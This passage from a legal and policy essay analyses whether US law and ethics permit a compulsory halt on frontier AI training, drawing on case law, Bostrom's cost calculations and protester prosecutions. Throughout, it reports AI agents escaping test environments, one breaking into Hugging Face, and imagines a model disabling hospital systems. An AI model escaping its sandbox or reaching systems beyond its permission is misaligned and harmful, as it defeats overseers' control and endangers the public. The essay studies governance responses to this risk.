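A win for OpenAI there would do little to protect N6. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the free-speech group FIRE, defends chatbots by citing *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable after two readers of its mushroom guide ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. But FIRE concedes that the First Amendment may not apply in the same way to an AI agent that acts in the world. An agent that breaks into Hugging Face is not informing anybody, so the free-speech objection is weakest for this kind of conduct, which is also the strongest evidence of danger.

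### How closely a court would examine a ban

If the First Amendment applies, the outcome depends largely on which test the court uses. A law that targets speech for its content must pass strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. A law that restricts speech for some other reason gets intermediate scrutiny, so it must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

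The closest precedent is the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the American service or have it shut down. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law without dissent. They accepted that Congress wanted to keep China from collecting the data of 170 million American users, a purpose unrelated to what people posted. They also noted that TikTok could not escape the law by changing its speech.

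By the same reasoning, a limit on computing power looks neutral because it depends on the number of operations, and Northfield could not avoid it by giving N6 different opinions. But the sponsors' reasons would also matter. Wanting to stop N6 because it might attack power grids would be a neutral reason. If they feared that it would explain nerve agents or win people over to extremism, they would be objecting to what the model might say, and a judge could apply strict scrutiny. TikTok and the creators who sued alongside it pointed to a similar mixed motive, since the government also feared covert manipulation of the videos people saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law anyway because it was satisfied that Congress would have passed it over concerns about data collection alone. Sponsors of a halt would be wise to build a record on hacking and loss of control that could support the law by itself.

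Northfield would then propose something milder, such as the secure test environments and better monitoring that California wants from OpenAI. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government need not choose the mildest measure that works. Courts also defer to Congress's predictions when the evidence is incomplete, if its inferences are reasonable. A statute therefore has a large advantage over the San Francisco lawsuit, in which the nonprofits have to persuade a judge that harm is likely.

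The justices stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their ruling, and China's role was a major reason for their deference. Northfield is an American company under no foreign power's control, so judges would probably examine the evidence more closely. They would probably also be less willing to accept a permanent ban than a pause of a year or two, since a pause burdens less speech and would require Congress to revisit the evidence.

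Restrictions on research would be the hardest to defend in court. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict work on better algorithms, and a ban on publishing such work would single out ideas by their subject. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the order. A judge would want much more proof of danger for algorithms that make training cheaper than for bomb designs.

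If releasing a model required a licence, an official could refuse N5 over its politics and call the reason safety. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large events in parks because it applied regardless of what speakers would say and gave officials definite standards that a court could check. An AI licensing law would need to meet both conditions. The administration's "voluntary framework" would be a poor template because it is unpublished.

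### Whether the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". A company that wins a takings claim gets money, but the halt usually stays in force. The cost of compensation could still deter Congress, given what the frontier companies are worth.

Suppose Northfield also owns data centres built for training, worth $20 billion. N4's weights are worth $30 billion, N5's $10 billion and the half-trained N6's $5 billion, so these assets are worth $65 billion in total. Congress then forbids further training and new releases but lets the company go on selling N4. The data centres can still run N4 for customers, but they are worth only $12 billion for that use. N5 and N6 are worth nothing while the ban lasts. Northfield's assets are now worth $42 billion, about 35 per cent less than before.

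The company would first claim a total loss, because *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) normally requires the government to pay when a regulation leaves land with no economic value. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state barred him from building on them. Northfield would argue that N6 is a separate piece of property and has lost all its value. But courts usually consider an owner's property as a whole, and the Court in *Lucas* warned that owners of goods, unlike landowners, should expect that new rules might make their goods worthless. The D.C. Circuit (2024) rejected a similar claim by TikTok because the company still had a user base, a brand and other assets to sell.

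In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders in Native American artefacts challenged a federal ban on selling eagle feathers, including feathers they had acquired legally. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the traders could keep the feathers, give them away or charge people to see them. Northfield could likewise keep N5's weights.

That would leave the three-part test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let the city block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal without paying the owner. Judges consider the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested and the character of the government's action. A 35 per cent loss is small for these cases. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) a brewer received no compensation when the state prohibited beer, although his $10,000 brewery was worth at most $2,500 for any other purpose. Northfield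 could hardly claim that regulation was a surprise, since the industry's leaders have asked for it for years. A ban that protects the public from a danger is also easier to defend than one that gives the public a benefit at one owner's expense.

*Mugler* suggests that a government never has to pay when it prohibits a harmful use, but *Lucas* narrowed that rule. A legislature that wipes out the value of land must pay, even if it calls the use harmful, unless it can show that older principles, such as nuisance law, already prohibited the use. If the San Francisco nonprofits persuaded California's courts that unsafe training is a public nuisance, the government could cite the ruling to defend against a takings claim.

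A temporary halt is even less likely to require compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. But the government generally has to pay when it takes possession of goods, as the Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned raisins. If officials seized the model weights of a company that had obeyed the law, the government would probably owe it compensation. The Sanders bill requires surrender only from companies that break the ban, and courts treat forfeiture for an offence differently.

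### Laws that name a company

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without a trial. In *United States v. Brown* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime for a Communist Party member to serve as a union official. The Court held that Congress could bar dangerous people from such posts by a general rule but could not itself decide who those people were.

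A law that names somebody is not an attainder unless it also punishes them. After Richard Nixon resigned, Congress passed an act that took control of his presidential papers and tapes. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), reasoning that Nixon was "a legitimate class of one" because other presidents' papers were already in libraries or on their way there.

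In TikTok's case, the D.C. Circuit tested for punishment by asking whether the burden resembled historical punishments such as confiscation or exclusion from a profession, whether the law reasonably served a purpose other than punishment, and whether Congress clearly intended to punish. TikTok lost on all three tests. The app could return to the market whenever its parent sold it, and the court compared the law to ordinary limits on the lines of business a company may enter. The judges relied on *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), in which the same court let Congress remove a Russian company's antivirus software from federal computers.

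Northfield's best precedent is *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002), in which the Second Circuit held that the Bill of Attainder Clause protects corporations and that a New York law was an attainder. The law, passed in 2000, stopped the utility Consolidated Edison from charging its customers for the costs of an outage at its Indian Point nuclear reactor. The D.C. Circuit has only assumed that the clause covers corporations, while stressing that they differ from human beings.

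A law that barred Northfield by name from training until it met a safety standard would probably survive a bill of attainder challenge, because the company could resume training by meeting the standard. A permanent ban would be much more vulnerable, especially if members of Congress had spent the debate denouncing the company's chief executive. A few angry speeches would not be enough, since the Court requires "unmistakable evidence" of intent to punish. A law that banned Altman or Amodei by name from working in AI would conflict directly with *Brown*, and one that sent them to prison would clearly be a bill of attainder.

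### Hearings, definitions and rivals

Due process normally entitles a company to notice and a hearing when officials single it out, but not when Congress passes a general law. To decide how much of a hearing is required, judges weigh what the company stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the government's need for speed. In an emergency, the hearing can come after the government acts. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine at once, partly because the operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

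The AI Kill Switch Act follows a similar timetable, though the secretary's silence counts as a refusal. The company could then go to court, which probably makes the procedure constitutional. The Fable letter would have been harder to defend. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. Anthropic says the letter it received gave no details of the security concern.

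Due process also requires a criminal law to be clear about what it forbids. A limit of 10²⁵ operations meets that requirement because an engineer can calculate the total before a run begins. The Sanders bill's definition of superintelligence is too vague to meet it, because it depends on matching humans across "a broad range" of tasks and nobody can be sure how broad that range must be. A wrong guess could mean 20 years in prison. Punishing only reckless violations reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

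A company barred from training while its rivals continue would also claim unequal treatment. For ordinary business regulation, courts accept almost any rational distinction, and a legislature may address a problem one piece at a time. Courts require a stronger justification when a law burdens a single publisher or broadcaster. The D.C. Circuit once struck down a measure that targeted one media owner "with the precision of a laser beam" without adequate justification. Congress could justify a law against OpenAI alone by citing its record of escaped agents, but OpenAI would reply that every major laboratory has found the same problem.

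### What a state could do alone

Congress's power over interstate commerce also limits the states, even when Congress has not acted. A state may not favour its own businesses over those from other states, and a judge may strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens. Farmers in other states, who raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat, had to change their barns or lose the California market. A state can therefore probably forbid the sale of models trained above a threshold, even if the company trained them elsewhere. It can also forbid training on its own territory. It has a much weaker claim to forbid training elsewhere, which further weakens Florida's request against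 OpenAI.

Congress can override state laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it failed in the Senate, where several Republicans called it a "giveaway to Big Tech" (Teo and Inam, *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles*). That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the task force still needs a legal ground for each case. States can also weaken their own laws under pressure, without any federal override. Colorado repealed its main AI law after industry lobbying and legal challenges and replaced it with lighter disclosure rules for 2027 (Frankel, 2026, *AI Reporter*).

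A federal licensing law might displace a state halt even if the law did not mention state halts. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had found a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in 1983, but only because California's reason was economic; Congress had reserved radiation safety for federal regulators. A state that halted AI for safety reasons would have a strong legal position today, but could lose it as soon as Congress created a federal AI regulator.

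### Four designs compared

| Design | Free speech | Property | Attainder | Procedure and equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ban above a compute threshold | Probably survives intermediate scrutiny | Payment unlikely while older models stay on sale | No serious objection | Clear rule, no individual hearings |
| Ban that names firms | Invites suspicion of a hidden motive | Much the same | Serious risk if permanent | Must explain why rivals are exempt |
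| Temporary order after an incident | Strong reason, but cutting off a current model burdens its users | Payment unlikely for a short stop | Little risk under a general statute | Needs stated reasons and a prompt hearing |
| State ban | Same tests, probably with less deference on national security | Much the same | Same prohibition | Same tests, plus the limits on regulating other states |

The general ban is the safest design for a long halt. Its main weakness is that Congress would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved. A low enough threshold would catch university researchers and small companies whose work poses little danger, and they would have better free-speech claims than Northfield.

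If Congress named the firms in the statute, it would not have to define frontier AI. But naming them adds two constitutional objections and leaves out any company founded later. A general rule that happens to cover only five companies would achieve nearly as much with far less risk.

A temporary order is easiest to justify in the first days after an attack, when the evidence is fresh and the government's need for speed is obvious. Each extension would be harder to justify. If Northfield had fixed the flaw that let its agents escape, officials would need new evidence to keep N6 switched off. If they renewed the order indefinitely, it would have to meet the standards for a ban.

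The state ban could survive a constitutional challenge and still not stop development. California could lawfully forbid Northfield to train N6 at a data centre in Fresno, but Northfield could move the work to Nevada. Although N6 would still exist, a ban on sales would hurt more, because few companies can afford to give up California's customers.

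## Whether a compulsory halt is morally justified

A general ban on training N6 would probably survive in court, but legislators would still need a good reason to pass it, because Northfield has broken no law. The argument for a compulsory halt has five premises:

1. Frontier development imposes a serious risk of death on people who have not consented to it.
2. A state may forbid people to impose such risks.
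3. A halt would reduce the risk.
4. No milder measure would reduce it enough.
5. The benefits lost through a halt do not outweigh the reduction.

Someone can believe that AI may well kill everyone and still reject a halt, for instance because the work would continue abroad. The argument from extinction risk may also justify one kind of halt but not another.

### Risk without consent

Northfield's engineers and investors chose to build N6. Everyone else would bear the risk without having chosen it, including children and people in countries where Northfield has no customers. Drivers endanger strangers too, but most of those strangers benefit from road travel themselves. Northfield's subscribers accepted its terms of service, but they can't consent for anyone else.

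One objection to a compulsory halt is that nobody knows how large the risk from AI is. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in other fields, put it at 0.38 per cent. Hubinger and Yudkowsky think the risk is much higher.

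Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how slight a chance of harm can violate someone's rights. If any chance did, nobody would be allowed to light a stove in a block of flats, so a right not to be endangered must either begin at some level of risk or give way when the risk is small and the activity useful. British safety regulators set one such limit, treating a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industrial site may impose on a member of the public.

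Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the experts' 3 per cent is about 1 in 2,600 a year, nearly four times the British limit. The superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the limit. But regulators also want accidents to be rarer the more people they would kill. No chemical plant could kill everyone, so by that standard even the superforecasters' figure looks too high.

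All these numbers are guesses, since nobody has a record of past extinctions to count. But Northfield is imposing the risk, so it should have to show that the risk is small. Physicists did this for the Large Hadron Collider with their argument about cosmic rays. AI companies have offered nothing as good, and their agents have already escaped from tests.

### What a state may forbid

States already forbid people to impose much smaller risks. The police may stop a drunk driver who would most likely have got home safely, and a nuclear operator needs a licence even if its reactor has never leaked. John Stuart Mill wanted the state to leave people alone unless they harmed others, but he conceded in *On Liberty* (1859) that a "definite risk of damage" also takes an act out of "the province of liberty".

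Northfield could base an objection on the word "definite". Engineers can describe step by step how a reactor melts down, but nobody can describe in the same detail how N6 would kill people. If a state may ban work because of a conjecture, it could ban almost any new science.

Waiting for firmer evidence is usually sensible, because most people survive the first accident and regulators can learn from it. They couldn't do so if the first serious accident killed everyone. This justifies acting early against dangers that are fatal and irreversible. It wouldn't justify a halt over chatbots that give bad medical advice, since a state can correct that mistake after it happens.

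### Whether the danger would move abroad

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move the work to less cooperative states or hide it. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, companies could make a sudden leap when it ended, which might be more dangerous than steady progress.

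If MIRI is right that China is about six months behind, a Chinese company would probably be ahead for the last 18 months of a two-year American halt. Whether that is worse than an American company being ahead depends on how careful the Chinese company is, which the US government couldn't know or control. Supporters of a halt can reply that six months without any advance at the frontier would still be valuable, and that the United States and its allies could slow China by withholding chips.

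Chips are also central to MIRI's treaty plan. The companion page to *If Anyone Builds It*, which calls its ideas "first-draft", says that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a 200-ton machine needed to produce the best ones. A country would probably need more than ten years to build its own supply chain.

A large data centre is also hard to hide. A leading model took more than 100,000 chips to train in 2025, and each of those chips uses about as much power as an American home. The page gives the example of Cheyenne Mountain, an American military bunker whose diesel generators could probably run about 10,000 chips on roughly one tanker of fuel a day. A bunker with 200,000 chips would need 20 tankers a day, which people would notice.

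Inspectors would have to do more than find the buildings. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis grade the measures that a halt might require by whether the technology exists. The table gives examples from both ends of their scale.

| What inspectors must establish | Ready now | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Sales records, visits to data centres | Chips that report their own location |
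| Whether anyone is making more | Watching for new factories | Checking that new chips contain the agreed controls |
| What the chips are doing | Controls on the whole data centre | Monitoring by software or built into the chip |
| Whether models can spread | Limits on access and open release | Models that run only on approved chips |

Most of the plans that Barnett and colleagues examined depend on something in the last column. The third row is the biggest problem for a halt that leaves N4 in service. Inspectors would have to distinguish chips answering N4's customers from chips training N6. Modern training includes long stretches in which the model practises tasks, and these can look much like ordinary use. Governments could avoid the problem by switching off every chip, but subscribers would then lose N4.

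A worldwide ban on making AI chips would be easier to police, because rivals can tell from outside whether a factory is running. Barnett and colleagues think it might delay dangerous AI by decades if it came soon enough. But it wouldn't cover chips that already exist, including those N6 is training on. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years, so each year without a ban would leave more chips outside it.

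None of these measures would recover a stolen copy of N5, which a thief could run on far fewer chips than Northfield needed to train it. A halt therefore works best before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. A treaty that included both the United States and China would probably reduce the risk even if some countries cheated a little, but a long American halt without China might not reduce it at all.

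### Voluntary pauses, audits and liability

In 2026 AI companies stopped some of their work without a court order. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. These pauses are the best evidence that compulsion isn't needed, since both companies gave up valuable time.

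But the companies also decided what to stop and when to resume. About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another agent escaped and the company paused training again. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company in a close race has the strongest reason to cut corners, so the promise no longer applies when it would matter most. Competitors could agree to pause together, but an antitrust suit already accuses them of making such an agreement.

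The White House accord of 29 September, which six technology companies signed, is weaker still. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Compulsory audits would be a more serious alternative. Barnett and colleagues rate outside testing of models as ready now, unlike several measures that a treaty would need. An auditor could check that Northfield's test environment has no route to the internet, but could not reliably certify that N6 is safe. When Bostrom includes safety tests in his calculations, he assumes that they can identify a terrible model but usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from a 20 per cent risk. This is only an assumption, but nobody has shown that real tests do better.

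Liability works only if somebody survives to sue and the company can pay. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed adding punitive damages to awards for smaller accidents, to reflect the catastrophe that might have followed. The company would then pay for a near miss while it still had money and courts still existed. The proposal would make companies more careful, but it depends on a smaller accident happening first.

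Audits and liability may well be enough for a model like N4. But if N6 could cause a catastrophe during training, a government needs a way to stop the training before that happens. It could forbid Northfield to continue until an independent body accepts Northfield's evidence that people can control N6. This is close to the standard that Altman proposed at the UN. To justify a permanent ban, campaigners would have to show that no evidence could ever be good enough.

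### What a year's delay would cost

A halt could also lead to deaths that AI might have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that humans could control might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence went well, everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it lengthens the average life if

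(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

That sum compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it counts against a permanent ban, but a temporary halt requires a different comparison. Suppose that a year's halt cuts the probability of extinction from 11 per cent to 10. In a world of 8 billion people, that would save 80 million lives on average. Suppose also that the halt delays superintelligence by a year, and that superintelligence has about a 90 per cent chance of going well, in which case it could prevent half of the roughly 62 million deaths that occur each year. The delay would then lose 62 million × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 28 million lives, on average. On these assumptions, the halt would save about 52 million more lives than it lost.

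The answer changes with the inputs:

| Fall in extinction probability | Share of a year's deaths AI could prevent | Lives the halt saves | Lives the delay costs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Half | 80 million | 28 million | +52 million |
| 1 point | All | 80 million | 56 million | +24 million |
| 0.5 points | All | 40 million | 56 million | −16 million |
| 0.1 points | Half | 8 million | 28 million | −20 million |

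If AI could prevent half the deaths, the halt breaks even when it lowers the risk by about 0.35 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent need only believe that a year of safety research would remove about a thirtieth of it. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent should reject the halt, because removing the entire risk would barely make up for the delay. The disagreement over probability therefore matters more here than it does to the question of rights.

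The 1,400 years make no difference to this comparison, because people would lose them whether they died in an extinction or while waiting out a delay. If superintelligence only restored ordinary lifespans, the case for a halt would be stronger, because most people who die in a given year are old and would have fewer years to gain. If curing them added ten years on average and extinction took 40 from the average person, a halt would need to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points to break even.

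Bostrom's own timing models are less favourable to waiting, partly because he assumes everyone has the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. In a world of 8 billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, so the assumption exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. Waiting is still the best choice in many of the cases he models, typically for less than ten years, and for longer when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

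He suggests reaching artificial general intelligence quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because researchers learn most about a system's dangers once they can study the system itself. Under this plan, Northfield could finish N6 but not release it. Like any ban on release, the plan would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

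In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive today and tells readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. If the calculation included ten future generations of 8 billion people each, the halt would break even at only about 0.03 points. Many philosophers would exclude those generations because they think people who never exist lose nothing.

A delay would also harm some people more than others. Someone with terminal cancer can't wait for a safer system the way a young, healthy person can, and Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours moving sooner. The halt MIRI proposes would let specialised medical AI continue, which would reduce this harm if such AI turned out to be good enough.

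But his comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen the patient's life. If Northfield goes ahead with N6, it exposes everyone who would have refused to the risk. A halt also overrides the wishes of sick people who would gladly take the chance. Northfield might kill people who would otherwise have lived, whereas the halt would leave people to die of illnesses that the government did not cause, and most moral traditions treat killing as worse than failing to save. But a government that imposes a halt is also stopping somebody else's attempt at a rescue, which is worse than declining to help. Consent should decide the matter when the numbers are close, but it can't justify a halt that barely reduces the risk.

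### What governments might do with the power

The calculation also omits the dangers of enforcement. Barnett and colleagues consider measures such as tracking key researchers' whereabouts, monitoring their computers and spying on foreign projects. They acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand international authority over AI. Bostrom warns that a strong system of control could push the world toward totalitarianism. He also thinks a national security exemption would move AI work into the military, where it would face less public scrutiny and might focus on destructive uses.

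Officials could also use the power against companies they dislike. A president could stop N6 because Northfield's chief executive had criticised him and claim that the model was dangerous, and secret evidence would make it hard to tell which reason was real. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic after a quarrel over contract terms, and the export-control order of June 2026 applied to one company's models without any published standard. Neither episode proves that officials invented the danger, but both show how much a company can lose before a court examines the government's reasons.

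A government that enforced a halt only against its critics, or exempted its own laboratories, could end up controlling the most powerful AI in the world. MIRI lists this concentration of power among the risks that a halt should prevent. The strongest reply to this objection is that a few executives already decide how much risk everyone else will bear, and voters cannot remove them.

A law can limit the abuse by applying one computing threshold to every developer, including government laboratories, and by requiring officials to publish their reasons and defend them in court. An expiry date would make legislators vote again, which would guard against a brief pause turning into a permanent ban, another of Bostrom's fears. Because a statute can include these limits, the danger of abuse is a stronger objection to open-ended emergency powers than to a general statute, though the limits work only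 if officials obey judges.

### Why the argument does not license private force

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a press conference for the protest group Stop AI that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). He was calling for non-violent action, but taken literally the image suggests a right of self-defence, and some people may conclude that they can use force themselves if the state won't.

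In April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The authorities accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, then 20, of the attack. He had been active on PauseAI's chat server, but Fortune (2026) reports that both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

The case for a halt relies on features of lawful government that a private attacker lacks. A legislature can hear evidence from both sides, bind every company to the same rule and repeal it if it proves mistaken. An attacker acts on their own estimate of the risk and cannot undo a death. Someone convinced that delay causes 170,000 deaths a day could claim the same right to attack regulators. Killing an executive, like jailing one, would not stop N6.

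Blocking a door is far less serious than arson, and one protester argued in court that the danger from AI excused it. On 22 February 2025, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, and other members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports that police told them they could continue on the public pavement a few feet away. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain.

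Kaufmyn relied on the defence of necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025) tells jurors that a defendant must prove six things, each more likely than not:

- she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil;
- she had no adequate legal alternative;
- her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided;
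- she actually believed that her acts were necessary;
- a reasonable person would have believed it too;
- she did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Her lawyers had subpoenaed Altman, hoping he would testify about the danger, but a judge quashed the subpoena in December 2025. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known AI researchers to warn about extinction, did testify for her. The jury rejected the defence and convicted her in June 2026, as International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports.

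Jurors do not give reasons, but it was hard for Kaufmyn to show that she had no legal alternative, since she could have protested on the pavement, lobbied legislators or supported a lawsuit. Her belief that the blockade was necessary was also hard to call reasonable, even for someone who accepted everything Russell said about the danger, because chaining an office door does not stop the chips in a distant data centre. We therefore cannot infer from the verdict what the jury thought about the risk of extinction.

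The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She went to jail on 14 August. Her lawyer said the judge had dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of free-speech problems, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, but later press reports still list it among her convictions.

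Kaufmyn's protest is easier to defend as civil disobedience, which means openly and non-violently breaking one law to persuade the public to change another. The protester accepts the penalty, as she did, and leaves the decision about a halt to lawmakers. By the time she was sentenced, Stop AI had begun demonstrating outside San Francisco's City Hall because, she said, the legislators inside are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

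## What crimes prosecutors could charge under present law

No American statute makes it a crime to train a dangerous model, so a prosecutor would have to charge OpenAI with an offence that legislators wrote with gunmen, hackers or careless drivers in mind. That case would be much harder to build than one against Wynd Kaufmyn, because prosecutors could show a jury exactly what she did at OpenAI's front door and that she did it on purpose.

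### Act, state of mind and cause

For most crimes, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant did something the law forbids, or failed to do something it requires, with the state of mind the offence specifies. If the offence involves a result, such as a death, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant caused it.

American lawyers often rank states of mind as the Model Penal Code does. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, published this model statute in 1962, and many states have copied parts of it. Suppose N5 escapes from a test and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. A Northfield engineer who wanted the patient to die acted purposely, and one who was practically certain that somebody would die acted knowingly. One who saw a serious risk of death and ran the test anyway was reckless. One who should have seen the risk but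 didn't was, at most, negligent.

To prove causation, the prosecutor must show that the death would not have happened without the defendant's act and that the link between them is close enough to make blame fair. Judges have traditionally held that another person's free and deliberate crime breaks the link, but they make exceptions when the crime was foreseeable. This matters for chatbots because a user who commits murder after asking for advice has made their own decision.

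A company has no mind, so courts look to its employees. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to favoured customers. Just Security's guide *Artificial Guilt?* explains that, under that ruling, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company can be guilty even if the employee disobeyed it. In 1972 an appeals court upheld a conviction of Hilton Hotels over a purchasing agent's threats to a supplier, although the threats broke company policy.

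For serious offences, many states follow the Model Penal Code and convict a company only if its board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime.

Both rules normally require at least one guilty person. Suppose one Northfield engineer knows that the test environment leaks and another knows that N5 can break into hospital networks, but neither knows both facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. Other courts have refused to combine what several innocent employees were thinking into one criminal intention, so a company whose teams rarely talk to each other may be harder to convict.

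A convicted company pays a fine or operates under court supervision, but its conviction doesn't make its executives guilty. Prosecutors must prove a case against each executive, which usually means proving what that person knew. A few regulatory laws punish managers without such proof.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Authorities say the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT how many victims it takes to get media coverage and when the student union would be busiest, according to WLRN's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026). His last question was about his shotgun's safety mechanism. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find on the internet and did not promote illegal activity.

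Attorney General Uthmeier announced the criminal investigation a year after the attack. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said. He later added the case of a man who had also asked ChatGPT questions and is accused of fatally stabbing two University of South Florida students.

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's legal theory rests on section 777.011 of Florida's statutes. Under that section, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime can be convicted as if they had committed it themselves, even if they were not at the scene (Florida Senate, *Principal in first degree*). The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) cites this rule as the basis for holding OpenAI responsible.

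The statute does not mention intent, but Florida's standard jury instruction does. The version that the Florida District Courts of Appeal (2013) quoted requires that the helper "had a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". The helper must also have done or said something that was meant to assist the crime and did so. ChatGPT's answers may well have helped the gunman, but the law does not recognise intentions in software. Prosecutors would therefore need to show that someone at OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen, and Uthmeier has not claimed that anyone did.

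Uthmeier has conceded that ChatGPT "is not a person", Newsday reports, but his comparison is also weak on intent. A librarian who told Ikner when the student union was busy, without guessing why he asked, would not be guilty of a crime. Even a librarian who grew suspicious and answered anyway would probably lack the conscious intent the instruction requires. The murder charge would fit only someone who understood what Ikner was planning and wanted him to succeed.

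Two federal prosecutions show how much evidence of purpose a court expects. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited prostitution adverts to disguise them and coached customers on getting past the site's moderators. Two executives pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others on some of the charges. The Justice Department indicted FedEx in 2014 for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings. It dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge questioned whether FedEx intended the drugs to be distributed illegally.

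Just Security's guide attributes the different results to how specific the help was, whether it mainly served criminals, and whether the company had built its business around them. ChatGPT's alleged answers were fairly specific. But OpenAI gave the gunman the same service it gives hundreds of millions of other people, most of whom are not planning a crime, so its case is much closer to FedEx's. Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, took a similar view of software in August 2025, when he said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about digital assets, and his policy does not bind Florida.

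### Recklessness as an alternative charge

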